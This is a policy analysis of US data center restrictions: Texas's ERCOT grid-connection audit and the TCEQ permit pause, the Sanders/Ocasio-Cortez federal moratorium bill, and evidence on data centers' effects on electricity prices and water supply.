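In Texas, the problem was the number of requests to connect to the grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which the Public Utility Commission supervises, runs the grid that serves most of the state. Its June 2026 forecasts implied that Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years. ERCOT itself said these forecasts were wrong because so many data centers had requested connections prematurely (Cobler, 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*).

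Inflated requests make planning harder. A developer may ask for power at several sites while intending to build at only one. If planners believe all the requests, they will plan power lines and plants that nobody needs, and serious projects will wait behind ones that will never be built.

That month, regulators approved a new process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT would study many projects together instead of separately. This makes sense because whether one site can connect depends on which others get built. Batch Zero covers "large loads," ERCOT's term for customers that want at least 75 MW. ERCOT sorts them into three groups. It treats "base load" projects as going ahead, uses the study to allocate capacity to "studied load" projects, and leaves out projects that do not qualify.

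To get into the base load group, many developers had to show commitment to a site. Depending on the route they used, this could mean controlling the land, providing financial security, ordering equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, and having contracts with builders and a confirmed customer. They also had to supply technical models of how the site would behave on the grid. In a presentation to the commission on 20 August, ERCOT (2026) reported that it had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% (about 52) acceptable at first. The low acceptance rate shows how much work remained before ERCOT could rely on the applications, although a bad model does not prove that a project is speculative.

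On 10 June, before the pause, Governor Greg Abbott had also directed regulators to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need, so that households would not bear the cost, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026).

### The directive of 3 August

On 3 August 2026 Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center advancing through the connection process before any of them could move forward. Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives the scale of the problem as more than 474 GW of connection requests, over five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever recorded. About 90% of this, or roughly 427 GW, was for data centers. Each project had to disclose:

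- the tax breaks, grants and other public money it received or expected
- its expected yearly and peak electricity use, and any plans to generate its own power
- its expected yearly and peak water use, where the water would come from and how it would cool its computers
- what it would do about noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- who owned and controlled it

Much of this information has nothing to do with whether the grid can supply a site. A developer's tax breaks, for example, do not affect the load on a substation. Abbott could get the information because developers needed the state's agreement to connect. The tax breaks had become expensive, though. DLA Piper reports that Texas's sales tax exemptions for data centers were worth an estimated $14.6 million in 2014–2015 and are projected to reach $3.3 billion in 2028–2029.

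ERCOT had already planned to audit projects, but Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that the directive changed the timetable and added requirements. The pause was new. ERCOT stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more the final approval they need to start drawing power, and suspended the Batch Zero study.

Several kinds of project could continue:

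- Data centers and crypto mines between 25 and 75 MW could still connect through their local utilities. In April ERCOT had counted 157 of these, with a total of about 8.8 GW.
- Factories and other large customers that are not data centers could still get approval to draw power.
- Developers could keep building. In Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, a photograph from 26 August shows construction continuing at the Stargate AI site in Abilene.

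The directive also did not stop data centers with their own power plants from operating off the grid. Such sites still need environmental permits, which Abbott did not pause until September.

### BloombergNEF's estimate of the delay

Three days after the directive, the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 GW is only about 12% of the data center capacity in the queue, but it equals about 40 sites the size of the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle.

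The estimate is best read as the capacity at risk of delay, because ERCOT had not yet explained how it would carry out the pause when BloombergNEF made it. On 20 August ERCOT identified 17 data centers and crypto mines that needed only its final approval to start drawing power by the end of 2026. They expect to reach a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW, but only over five years.

| Group of projects | Capacity | Source |
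|---|---|---|
| All requests to connect to the ERCOT grid | 474 GW | Office of the Texas Governor |
| Data center projects that the audit could delay | 49.8 GW | BloombergNEF, in Patel |
| Sites of 25 to 75 MW that could continue | 8.8 GW | ERCOT |
| Large sites ready except for final approval | 6.6 GW | ERCOT |

ERCOT also tried to keep the pause from delaying projects due in 2027. A large site cannot start drawing power until ERCOT has included it in a quarterly test of the grid's stability, and only projects with a final classification could enter that test. Because the audit had postponed all final classifications, every project would have missed the August and November tests. ERCOT asked regulators to let it admit projects with a provisional classification. The change covered six large loads, totaling 1,959 MW, that were expected to connect in early 2027, and up to 17 more, totaling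 6,874 MW, that were expected to connect that spring. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that regulators approved ERCOT's requests, but that the main Batch Zero study would miss its original deadline of 9 April 2027.

The estimated cost also looks smaller next to the cost of building. Spread over 49.8 GW, $15 billion comes to

$15 billion ÷ 49.8 GW = about $300 million per gigawatt.

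Building and equipping a gigawatt of data center capacity costs tens of billions of dollars, so this cost is around 1% of the investment. A month's delay would cost a developer far more if the building were finished and full of idle chips than if construction had not begun. But a delay on this scale is unlikely to persuade many AI companies to leave Texas.

### A second pause, on environmental permits

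On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues permits for air pollution and for stormwater from construction sites. He told it to wait until ERCOT "completes its review".

This closed part of a gap in the August directive, because on-site gas generators need an air permit. For the seven weeks before 21 September, a developer without a grid connection could still apply for an air permit. Texas has no state law on where on-site gas plants may be built and no general requirement for a state environmental review. University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* explains that the air permit is in practice the main state approval that can affect the huge private power plants planned for data centers.

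The permit pause did not work well at first. The advocacy group Public Citizen and the research group FracTracker Alliance counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ said it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). It then suspended the permits in question, shut down its automated online filing system and made applicants file on paper so that staff could check each application. The automated system had apparently been approving some construction permits without anyone asking whether they were for a data center.

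TCEQ resumed normal reviews in mid-November, while the grid audit continued. Abbott's office told the agency on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune story.

| | Grid connections | Environmental permits |
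|---|---|---|
| Agency | ERCOT, under the Public Utility Commission | TCEQ |
| Pause ordered | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| What stopped | Final approval for data centers of 75 MW or more, and the Batch Zero study | Air and stormwater permits for data center projects |
| Position at the start of December | Checks on projects still required | Reviews resumed in mid-November |

Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign, complaining that the agency had resumed issuing permits before ERCOT had shared its findings with communities, and without explaining how those findings would affect its decisions. The complaint has some merit, because Abbott had told TCEQ to wait for ERCOT to complete its review, and in November ERCOT had collected the answers but had not yet reported on them.

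### The audit in December

ERCOT split the audit into two reviews, so reports give different numbers of projects. One checks whether the large loads provisionally admitted to Batch Zero meet its entry requirements. Cobler puts the number of projects facing an audit at up to 300. The other, the community impact review, is a survey that collects the information Abbott asked for and includes sites as small as 25 MW. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) describes this survey, which eventually went to 465 projects.

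The two reviews also have different consequences. ERCOT will remove a project from Batch Zero if it fails the eligibility check or does not respond. For the community review, ERCOT plans to prepare a confidential version of its report that names the projects that did not respond. By early November, 93% of the 465 projects had responded, leaving about 33 that had not. Abbott had said that any project failing to meet the requirements "must be denied connection", but ERCOT has not set a limit on water use or tax breaks that would disqualify a project, so the community review so far appears mainly to collect information.

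The eligibility check can shrink the queue more. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) gave provisional results on 3 September. Some developers had to fix their technical models or submit new evidence, and those left out could dispute the decision. ERCOT had earlier received 41 requests to waive an entry requirement. It did not plan to pursue 27 of them, most of which came from projects without the necessary grid study. A project that misses Batch Zero must wait for a later study.

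On 1 December ERCOT still stated on its *Large Load Integration* web page that it would give final classifications only after verification. ERCOT plans to file both reports on 10 December, and the commission will discuss them on 17 December. If the pause on final approvals ends then, a data center that was ready on 3 August will have waited about four and a half months.

Abbott lost his bid for reelection on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature protects Texans, as Bickerton reports. She also wants data center companies to hire union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements. She takes office in January 2027, shortly after the legislature begins a regular session that lasts until about the end of May. If lawmakers fail to agree by then, they will have to wait for the next regular session in 2029 unless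 the governor calls a special one.

Hinojosa may also find it harder than Abbott did to get a pause. Texas governors appoint the members of the utility commission and TCEQ to staggered six-year terms, so she will start with commissioners Abbott chose. By the time she takes office, ERCOT may already have approved the 17 large sites that were waiting in August.

### Writing rules and removing speculative projects

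Both governors cited electricity, water and effects on neighbors, but their pauses affect serious projects differently. New York's order holds up well-funded developers and speculators alike if their applications were incomplete on 14 July, giving officials time to decide what to require of them. Under the Texas audit, a developer with land, contracts and equipment should pass, while one that has only filed a request should drop out, leaving more grid capacity for the others. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* describes the audit as another filter between requested capacity and capacity that will receive power.

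The Texas pause could speed up frontier AI in the long run. The companies that build the largest AI sites have money and customers, so they are better able than most to meet ERCOT's requirements. If the audit removes 200 GW of projects that nobody was going to build, the amount of computing in Texas will not fall, and the remaining developers may get their connections sooner. This gain is uncertain because ERCOT still has to base its study on the remaining projects, and the study is already late.

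In the short run, a few months' delay in Texas could hold up more computing than a full year's pause in New York. Texas has more working data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to Bickerton. The 17 sites that ERCOT held back average about 390 MW each, though some are for cryptocurrency and their developers expect to take years to reach full power.

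Hinojosa's proposal would apply New York's approach at the scale of Texas. The audit ends once officials have checked the applications, but the proposed pause would last until lawmakers pass new protections, so it could stop projects that have already passed every check. For an AI company with a finished building in Texas, the pause would be a much bigger obstacle than the audit has been.

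## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill: a national moratorium for AI safety

A bill in Congress would apply Hinojosa's approach to the whole country. Before building could resume, the bill would require protections covering AI products and jobs as well as electricity and the environment. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026 as S. 4214, with no cosponsors, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. It has almost no chance of becoming law while Donald Trump is president, but it is the clearest attempt so far to use a data center moratorium to slow AI.

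### What the findings cite

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begins with findings, which state a law's purpose but impose no duties. Ten of them warn about AI, six of those about jobs. Another cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20%. Only one finding mentions electricity, in connection with Meta's huge data center in Louisiana, and none mentions water.

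The other six findings cite calls to regulate or slow AI. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, later called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favor slowing down if other countries did too.

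None of the quoted statements is a call to halt construction. The 2023 letter would have stopped the largest training runs, whereas the bill would stop the construction of new data centers and let training continue in existing ones. Hassabis and Amodei also made their support depend on what other countries did, but the American halt would begin regardless. The findings therefore make a better case for slowing AI than for doing so by halting construction.

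### Which data centers it covers

A site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of these tests:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware by bringing liquid to the components or submerging them.

The bill can cover sites below 20 MW. A 10 MW site that trains models at scale would count, though the bill does not define "at scale". The power test makes it harder for the owner of a large site to avoid the bill by denying that the site does AI work. A 25 MW site with older, air-cooled racks would fall outside the bill unless it ran AI at scale. Cooling towers alone would not bring it under the bill, because they remove heat from the building without carrying liquid to the components.

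The bill counts connected or adjacent sites under common control as one, so a developer could not get below 20 MW by splitting a project. It also has no land threshold, unlike the Dutch national limit, which developers can avoid by building upward.

### A halt that includes half-built sites

The bill would require that construction or upgrading of AI data centers not "commence or proceed" from the day it became law. The word "proceed" makes it much stricter than nearly all the local measures, because work would have to stop even at half-built sites. The bill has no exemption for projects with permits, contracts or finished foundations. Growth under old contracts, which continued in Dublin, would also stop if it required building or upgrading.

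The bill's enforcement provisions look weak by comparison. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine or prison term for a company that keeps building. The government would presumably have to ask a court to stop the construction.

### What would end the halt

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that:

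- federal officials review and approve AI products before release, so that they do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public
- new or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs
- affected communities can approve or reject each project

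One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

These conditions are very demanding. For example, a law can fund retraining or tax automation, but it is hard to see how it could guarantee that AI displaces no workers. However, one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could ignore the conditions and lift the moratorium with a one-sentence law.

The bill gets its force from a halt that continues by default. Either chamber of Congress could keep it in place by declining to act, and so could a president whose veto Congress could not override. A county pause, by contrast, usually lapses unless officials extend it. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also calls for a national halt, but a time-bound one, so that states and utility commissions can write rules.

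| Measure | Main stated concerns | Projects under way | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County law | Noise, water, power, tax rates | Existing data centers unaffected | Expires in early 2028 |
| New York executive order | Utility bills, water, noise | Complete applications continue | Lasts up to a year |
| Texas grid audit | Speculative requests, grid strain, local effects | Construction continues, but large sites wait for final approval to draw power | Officials finish checking projects |
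| Federal bill | AI safety, jobs, privacy, utility bills, environment | Construction stops | Congress passes a law ending it |

### The export clause

A construction halt in one country could push data center construction to another, as Singapore's pause helped to do in Johor. To prevent this, the bill would order the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that Congress would have to pass. The ban would also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within them.

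*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) also presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build dangerous AI. A country that wanted American chips would have to regulate AI first.

The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a ban on exporting "advanced AI chips", but the bill itself covers any semiconductor, computer, networking equipment or storage system intended for those uses. Probably no country has comparable laws today, and the United States would not have them when the ban took effect, so the ban would at first apply to allies as well as rivals. It would also outlast the moratorium, because the law ending the construction halt would not automatically end the export ban.

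The clause gives the United States the least influence over China. American rules already bar Chinese companies from importing the best chips, so China has less to lose than Malaysia or Germany. The ban also could not stop Chinese companies from making their own chips.

### What the bill leaves alone

Existing data centers and the chips in them could keep running. The bill does not limit the size of a training run, require safety tests during the halt or stop companies from releasing new models. A developer could move chips from serving customers to training, or rent more from a cloud company. It could also keep using data centers abroad that already had their chips.

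The bill does not say whether replacing old chips in an existing building counts as "upgrading", which may be its most important gap for AI developers. If replacement counts, there would be almost nowhere to install new American AI chips, since companies also could not put them in new buildings at home or export them to most countries. Frontier compute in the United States would nearly stop growing. If replacement is allowed, companies could keep adding computing power with the same electricity supply as chips become more efficient.

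The reporting rules also require little information about AI. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. The reports would not have to cover how many chips a site has, who uses them or what models they train, so officials would learn much more about a data center's effect on its neighbors than about its part in frontier AI.

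### Supporters with different reasons

Sanders said the bill targets data centers to slow AI and give Congress time to debate safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. Ocasio-Cortez has also cited government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

The idea of a national moratorium came from the environmental movement. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch first called for one in October 2025. Its managing director of policy, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said people mostly dismissed the idea at the time. In December the group and its allies wrote to Congress. Their letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), led with energy, water and pollution, and also cited job losses and social instability. The group's later petition for the bill, *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, cites water, energy bills and climate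 but doesn't mention the danger of losing control of AI.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium in June 2026. He says he wants one until the country can protect its "air, water, and power bills" (Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*).

Even the sponsors have described the bill in different ways. The March announcement warned of AI products that threaten "the future of humanity". In the corresponding passage, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her office, refers to "long-term economic and social stability", although it still quotes her on AI's "existential harm". Nine House Democrats cosponsored her bill when she introduced it.

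This coalition could split if Congress dealt with electricity separately. One rival proposal, the GRID Savings Act, would make data centers of at least 150 MW pay the grid costs they cause, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). Another, the bipartisan GRID Act, would keep new sites of at least 20 MW off the grid. Either could satisfy people worried about household bills and still let AI companies keep building, if the companies paid more or generated their own power.

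### Objections and replies

Opponents most often bring up China. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag", and that Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed. The sponsors answer with the bill's export ban. Sanders has also argued that the United States and China need an agreement, and pointed out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

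The arms control comparison supports a joint halt better than the bill's unilateral one. Reagan and Gorbachev limited both sides' weapons together, whereas S. 4214 would stop American construction before China had agreed to anything. Supporters could reply that an American halt would make an offer to China more credible, but the United States would also be giving up something it could have traded.

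According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the industry's Data Center Coalition said a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". That is plausible if the halt lasts. Existing services would keep running, but more customers would compete for a nearly fixed amount of computing, and prices would probably rise. AI companies might outbid hospitals or small businesses for the remaining capacity.

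The White House preferred voluntary commitments. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, pledged to build or buy power generation for their data centers and pay for the infrastructure upgrades. Sanders replied that voters need more than voluntary assurances. The pledge also doesn't cover most of the bill's concerns, since a company could keep it and still release a dangerous model.

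Many Democrats think a complete halt goes too far. Kathy Castor of Florida said Congress can't "just stop everything now" (Siegel 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said his party wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not opposed building them. By late July, Pallone had softened his position, saying he would first seek rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs and might seek a moratorium if that failed.

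### After the November elections

Neither version had moved beyond its first committees by the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Two weeks later, at an event hosted by Food & Water Watch, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, was still firmly opposed the next day, according to Patteson and Merino's *Daily on Energy* (2026).

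Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the current one ends in early January 2027. Pallone is likely to replace Guthrie as chair, which would give him a large say over whether the House version gets a vote. An analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that he expects a similar proposal but doesn't know how much support it will get.

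The bill does not seem to have enough votes to pass. Data Center Watch (2026) examined the public positions of 393 winning congressional candidates in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* and found that 16% supported a ban or moratorium. That is about 63 people across both chambers, while the House alone needs 218 votes for a majority if every member votes. The count also includes candidates who supported only local or state measures. The share was 23% among Democrats and 3% among Republicans. More members might vote for a bill if their leaders backed it, but the president could still veto it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Democrats are not close to the two-thirds majority they would need in each chamber to override a veto.

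Sanders has also sought to regulate AI directly. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on developing the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. That bill would restrict development in existing data centers, which the moratorium bill does not cover.

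*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders used a Senate speech on 1 December to call for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He said he would "rather be safe than sorry" and cited the year's local votes against data centers as an "unmistakable message" to Congress.

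## Whether the electricity and water complaints hold up

Local officials have mostly restricted data centers over electricity bills, water and strain on the grid, although Sanders treats the year's local votes as a message to Congress about AI. Each of these complaints is justified in some places, though the versions that circulate nationally are often exaggerated. The evidence usually supports making developers pay for what they need, and supports a pause mainly where money can't fix the problem quickly.

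### How a new data center changes other people's bills

A household's electricity bill covers both the electricity and the network that delivers it. The electricity itself makes up about 30 to 50% of the bill, according to the Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham, cited in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026). Most of the rest pays for power lines and substations. These costs are largely fixed, since a half-used substation costs about as much as a full one, and utilities recover them from all their customers.

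A large new customer can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. It pays part of the fixed costs, which leaves less for everyone else to pay. But it also makes the grid operator run power plants that cost more to operate, and the utility may have to build new lines.

Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. It has fixed costs of $600 million, or $60 per MWh, and buys electricity at $50, so its customers pay $110 on average. A 100 MW data center running at full load adds 876,000 MWh. If the existing network can serve it, fixed costs fall to

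$600 million ÷ 10.876 million MWh = about $55 per MWh.

Even if the extra demand raises the price of electricity by $2, customers pay about $2.80 less per MWh than before. But if the utility must spend another $60 million a year on lines and substations, they pay about $2.70 more. Customers break even when new network costs are about $31 million a year. The example assumes that the data center pays the same rate as everyone else, but large customers usually pay less, which leaves more of the cost to households.

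Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) finds that, in the past, growing demand tended to go with lower prices in US states, and that having many data centers did not seem to change this. It also warns that the past may be a poor guide, citing recent trends in PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Nationally, retail prices rose 2.6% faster than inflation in 2025, according to Utility Dive (2026). E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* notes that they had generally kept pace with inflation in previous years.

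### Where the 267% figure comes from

On 5 June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the electricity bills of people living near large data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years. In a fact-check for PolitiFact, McCullough traced the number to a Bloomberg analysis from September 2025. Bloomberg had looked at nodes, the points on the grid where the market sets local wholesale prices. At some nodes near data centers, the price utilities pay producers was 267% higher in April 2025 than in April 2020.

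Bloomberg measured wholesale electricity prices, not household bills. Warren, CBS News and Fortune all presented its figure as an increase in household bills, and PolitiFact rated Warren's claim "Mostly False". Even if a utility had bought all its power at the node where prices rose most, and supply had made up 30 to 50% of its customers' bills in 2020, those bills would have risen by 80 to 134%.

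The figure also doesn't show that data centers caused the increase. According to Futurism's *Power Play*, Bloomberg combined wholesale prices from the energy analytics firm Grid Status with data center locations from DC Byte. That shows where prices rose, but other things changed over the same period. Prices were also low at the start, in April 2020, because pandemic lockdowns had cut demand.

Between March 2021 and March 2026, residential electricity prices rose by 42% nationally, 94% in Washington, D.C., 74% in Maryland and 73% in Maine. Maine has nothing like Virginia's cluster of data centers, so other causes, such as fuel prices and an aging grid, can produce increases of this size.

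### Better estimates of the effect on prices

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) compares the US electricity market with and without data centers. For each hour from 2021 to late 2025, its model runs the cheapest available power plants until supply meets demand, and the most expensive plant running sets the price. The economists then subtracted data centers' estimated demand and ran the model again.

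They found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by a national average of 2 to 6%. In the region that includes northern Virginia, the increase was about $5 per MWh, or more than 10%. That would add about $50 a year to the bill of a household using 10,500 kilowatt-hours annually if the utility passed on the full increase. In Texas, the region with the second-most data centers, prices rose by less than $1 per MWh, probably because developers there have built so much new power supply.

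Andy Masley, a writer known for challenging claims about AI's use of resources, argues in *Data centers & electricity* that data centers had not raised the average American's electricity bill as of 2025. He is nearly right, because a 2 to 6% increase in a component that makes up 30 to 50% of the bill would add only 0.6 to 3% to the total. But the national average does not reflect what has happened in Virginia.

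It also leaves out what PJM pays power plants to be available at peak times. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data center demand had raised these payments by $9.3 billion, or 174%, for 2025–26. That demand includes forecasts, so customers are already paying for data centers that haven't been built. If developers have inflated PJM's forecasts as they did in Texas, some of that money will pay for sites that never open.

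Future increases could be much larger. Kay and colleagues estimate that wholesale prices could rise by about 20% by 2028 if construction is moderate, and by 50% if developers build everything they have announced and run it constantly, which the economists consider highly unlikely. Estimates for Virginia also vary widely. AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills* points out that a widely quoted 25% increase is the top of the range and the middle projection is 7%.

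### Who pays for Ireland's grid

Data centers use 23% of Ireland's electricity, so their effect on bills should be easier to see there. In 2026 Eve Ryan, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, studied how the country divides the cost of expanding its grid. She concluded that data centers pay connection fees but not the full cost of the reinforcement they make necessary, according to *Households footing bill for data centres, new report finds* (Finnerty, 2026). Network charges on everyone's bills cover part of the rest. Lynn Boylan, the Sinn Féin politician who launched the study, gave the example of a €100 million substation at Castlebaggot in West Dublin, whose entire capacity went to data centers.

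The regulator disagrees. Its chair, Fergal Mulligan, said that data centers "carry their fair proportion of network charges", according to the Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*. Both sides could be right if data centers pay the same network charges as other large customers, but those charges spread the cost of a substation that only data centers needed to other customers.

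Ryan's strongest point is that if the AI boom ends, companies can cancel their plans or leave, while households, still tied to the grid, would keep paying for equipment that nobody used. She recommends contracts, agreed in advance, that make developers pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it.

Data centers also affect the wholesale price. Fearon's *The Cost of Data Centres* uses hourly data from 2015 to 2023 to estimate how often their demand caused expensive gas plants to set the price. It puts the added cost at about €360 per household over the nine years, or €40 a year. Two groups that campaign on energy and climate, Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth Ireland, commissioned the study. Its estimates of future costs, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade*, range from a further €295 to €644 per household, depending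 on how fast data centers grow.

These findings support charging developers. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, lists terms that US utilities already use, including minimum monthly payments, contributions to construction, exit fees and contracts of more than ten years. In its worked example, a data center that paid for its own lines and substations would lower everyone else's bills. Such terms don't stop wholesale prices from rising, so developers may also need to add generation, as Ireland now requires. A pause makes sense only while regulators write these terms, because a contract signed before they are in place could leave households paying for years.

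Some Irish researchers want a longer halt for broader reasons. Fearon, Bresnihan and Brodie (2026), in *How we all pay for Big Tech*, calculate that the money invested in data centers could have built 50,000 homes between 2019 and 2024. This is a weak argument for a moratorium because American technology companies provided much of the money and would probably have built data centers elsewhere.

### Water: a small national share

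Han and colleagues project that US data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons from public water systems in 2030, or 0.6 to 1.1% of the total. Data centers would account for a larger share, 4 to 7%, of the water that does not return to the system, because they evaporate about three-quarters of what they take.

In the podcast interview *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley argues that even large numbers mean little without a comparison. He estimates that making a pair of jeans takes as much water as a million chatbot prompts. He says a town should compare a data center with other industries and consider what the town gets in return. By his account, the data centers that provide so much of Loudoun County's revenue use only about 10% of its water and 3% of its land. He calculates very roughly that the county could replace that water with water from a desalination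 plant 70 miles away for 2% of its annual revenue.

Masley has also found serious errors in popular writing about data centers. The book *Empire of AI* claimed that a planned site in Chile would use a thousand times as much water as a city of 88,000 people. Its author, Karen Hao, had received figures from the city in the wrong unit and assumed that the site would draw its emergency maximum all year. After correcting both errors, Masley put the site's use at 10 to 20% of the city's, which he acknowledges is still a lot for one building. The publisher issued a correction.

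His comparison with farms is less convincing. Farms mostly irrigate from wells, rivers and canals. Data centers, as he notes, mostly need treated water, so they compete with homes for capacity in the town's pipes and treatment plants. A county with plenty of water for corn can therefore still be unable to supply another data center in July.

### Water: local shortages on the hottest days

Han and colleagues tried to measure this problem in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. They took water and energy figures from the 2024 sustainability reports of 12 large operators and applied them to forecasts of data center growth. They then multiplied average use by a "peaking factor", the ratio of the busiest day to the average day, which they estimated from government and utility records. For a site that averages 190,000 gallons a day, a peaking factor of six gives

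190,000 × 6 = 1.14 million gallons on the busiest day.

One paper estimates that US data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if they continue to use water at the 2024 rate. For comparison, New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. If the industry uses 10% less water per unit of computing energy each year, the need falls to 227 to 604 million gallons a day. The new capacity would typically be worth around $10 billion, and up to $58 billion with high growth.

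These totals are uncertain because few operators publish their peak use. The data are also limited for companies that rent out data center space, which account for about 48% of the industry's energy use. The seven in the study cover only 22% of these companies' computing load.

The local cases are stronger evidence. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons of water a day, which could have used up the county's surplus. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of Georgia experts, warns that sudden demand of this kind forces utilities to invest early and may raise residents' water rates.

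A Meta data center in Lebanon, Indiana, is allocated 8 million gallons of water a day but may not get all of it until 2031. The expansion that will supply the surrounding development district takes about six years and costs more than $1 billion, part of which the state is paying. Officials in a Virginia county recorded that raising one project's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available to neighboring areas and hurt their development. The county would need new water sources decades earlier than planned.

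The strain on local water supplies varies widely, and in some places it would be very small. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) compared the water that ten US data centers evaporate on a peak day with the most their local utilities can deliver. The data centers' share ranged from 0.2% to 134% of that maximum, so a town can't judge its own risk from a national figure.

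When pipes and treatment plants are too small, the developer can pay to expand them. The developer of a Wisconsin project that asked for 1.2 million gallons a day paid more than $100 million for upgrades. Money helps less when the river or reservoir itself is short of water, because finding and developing a new source can take 20 years. Akinade and colleagues cite an estimate that a 250 MW site would take about 43% of the river water available during a drought in Phoenix, but almost none of it in The Dalles, Oregon.

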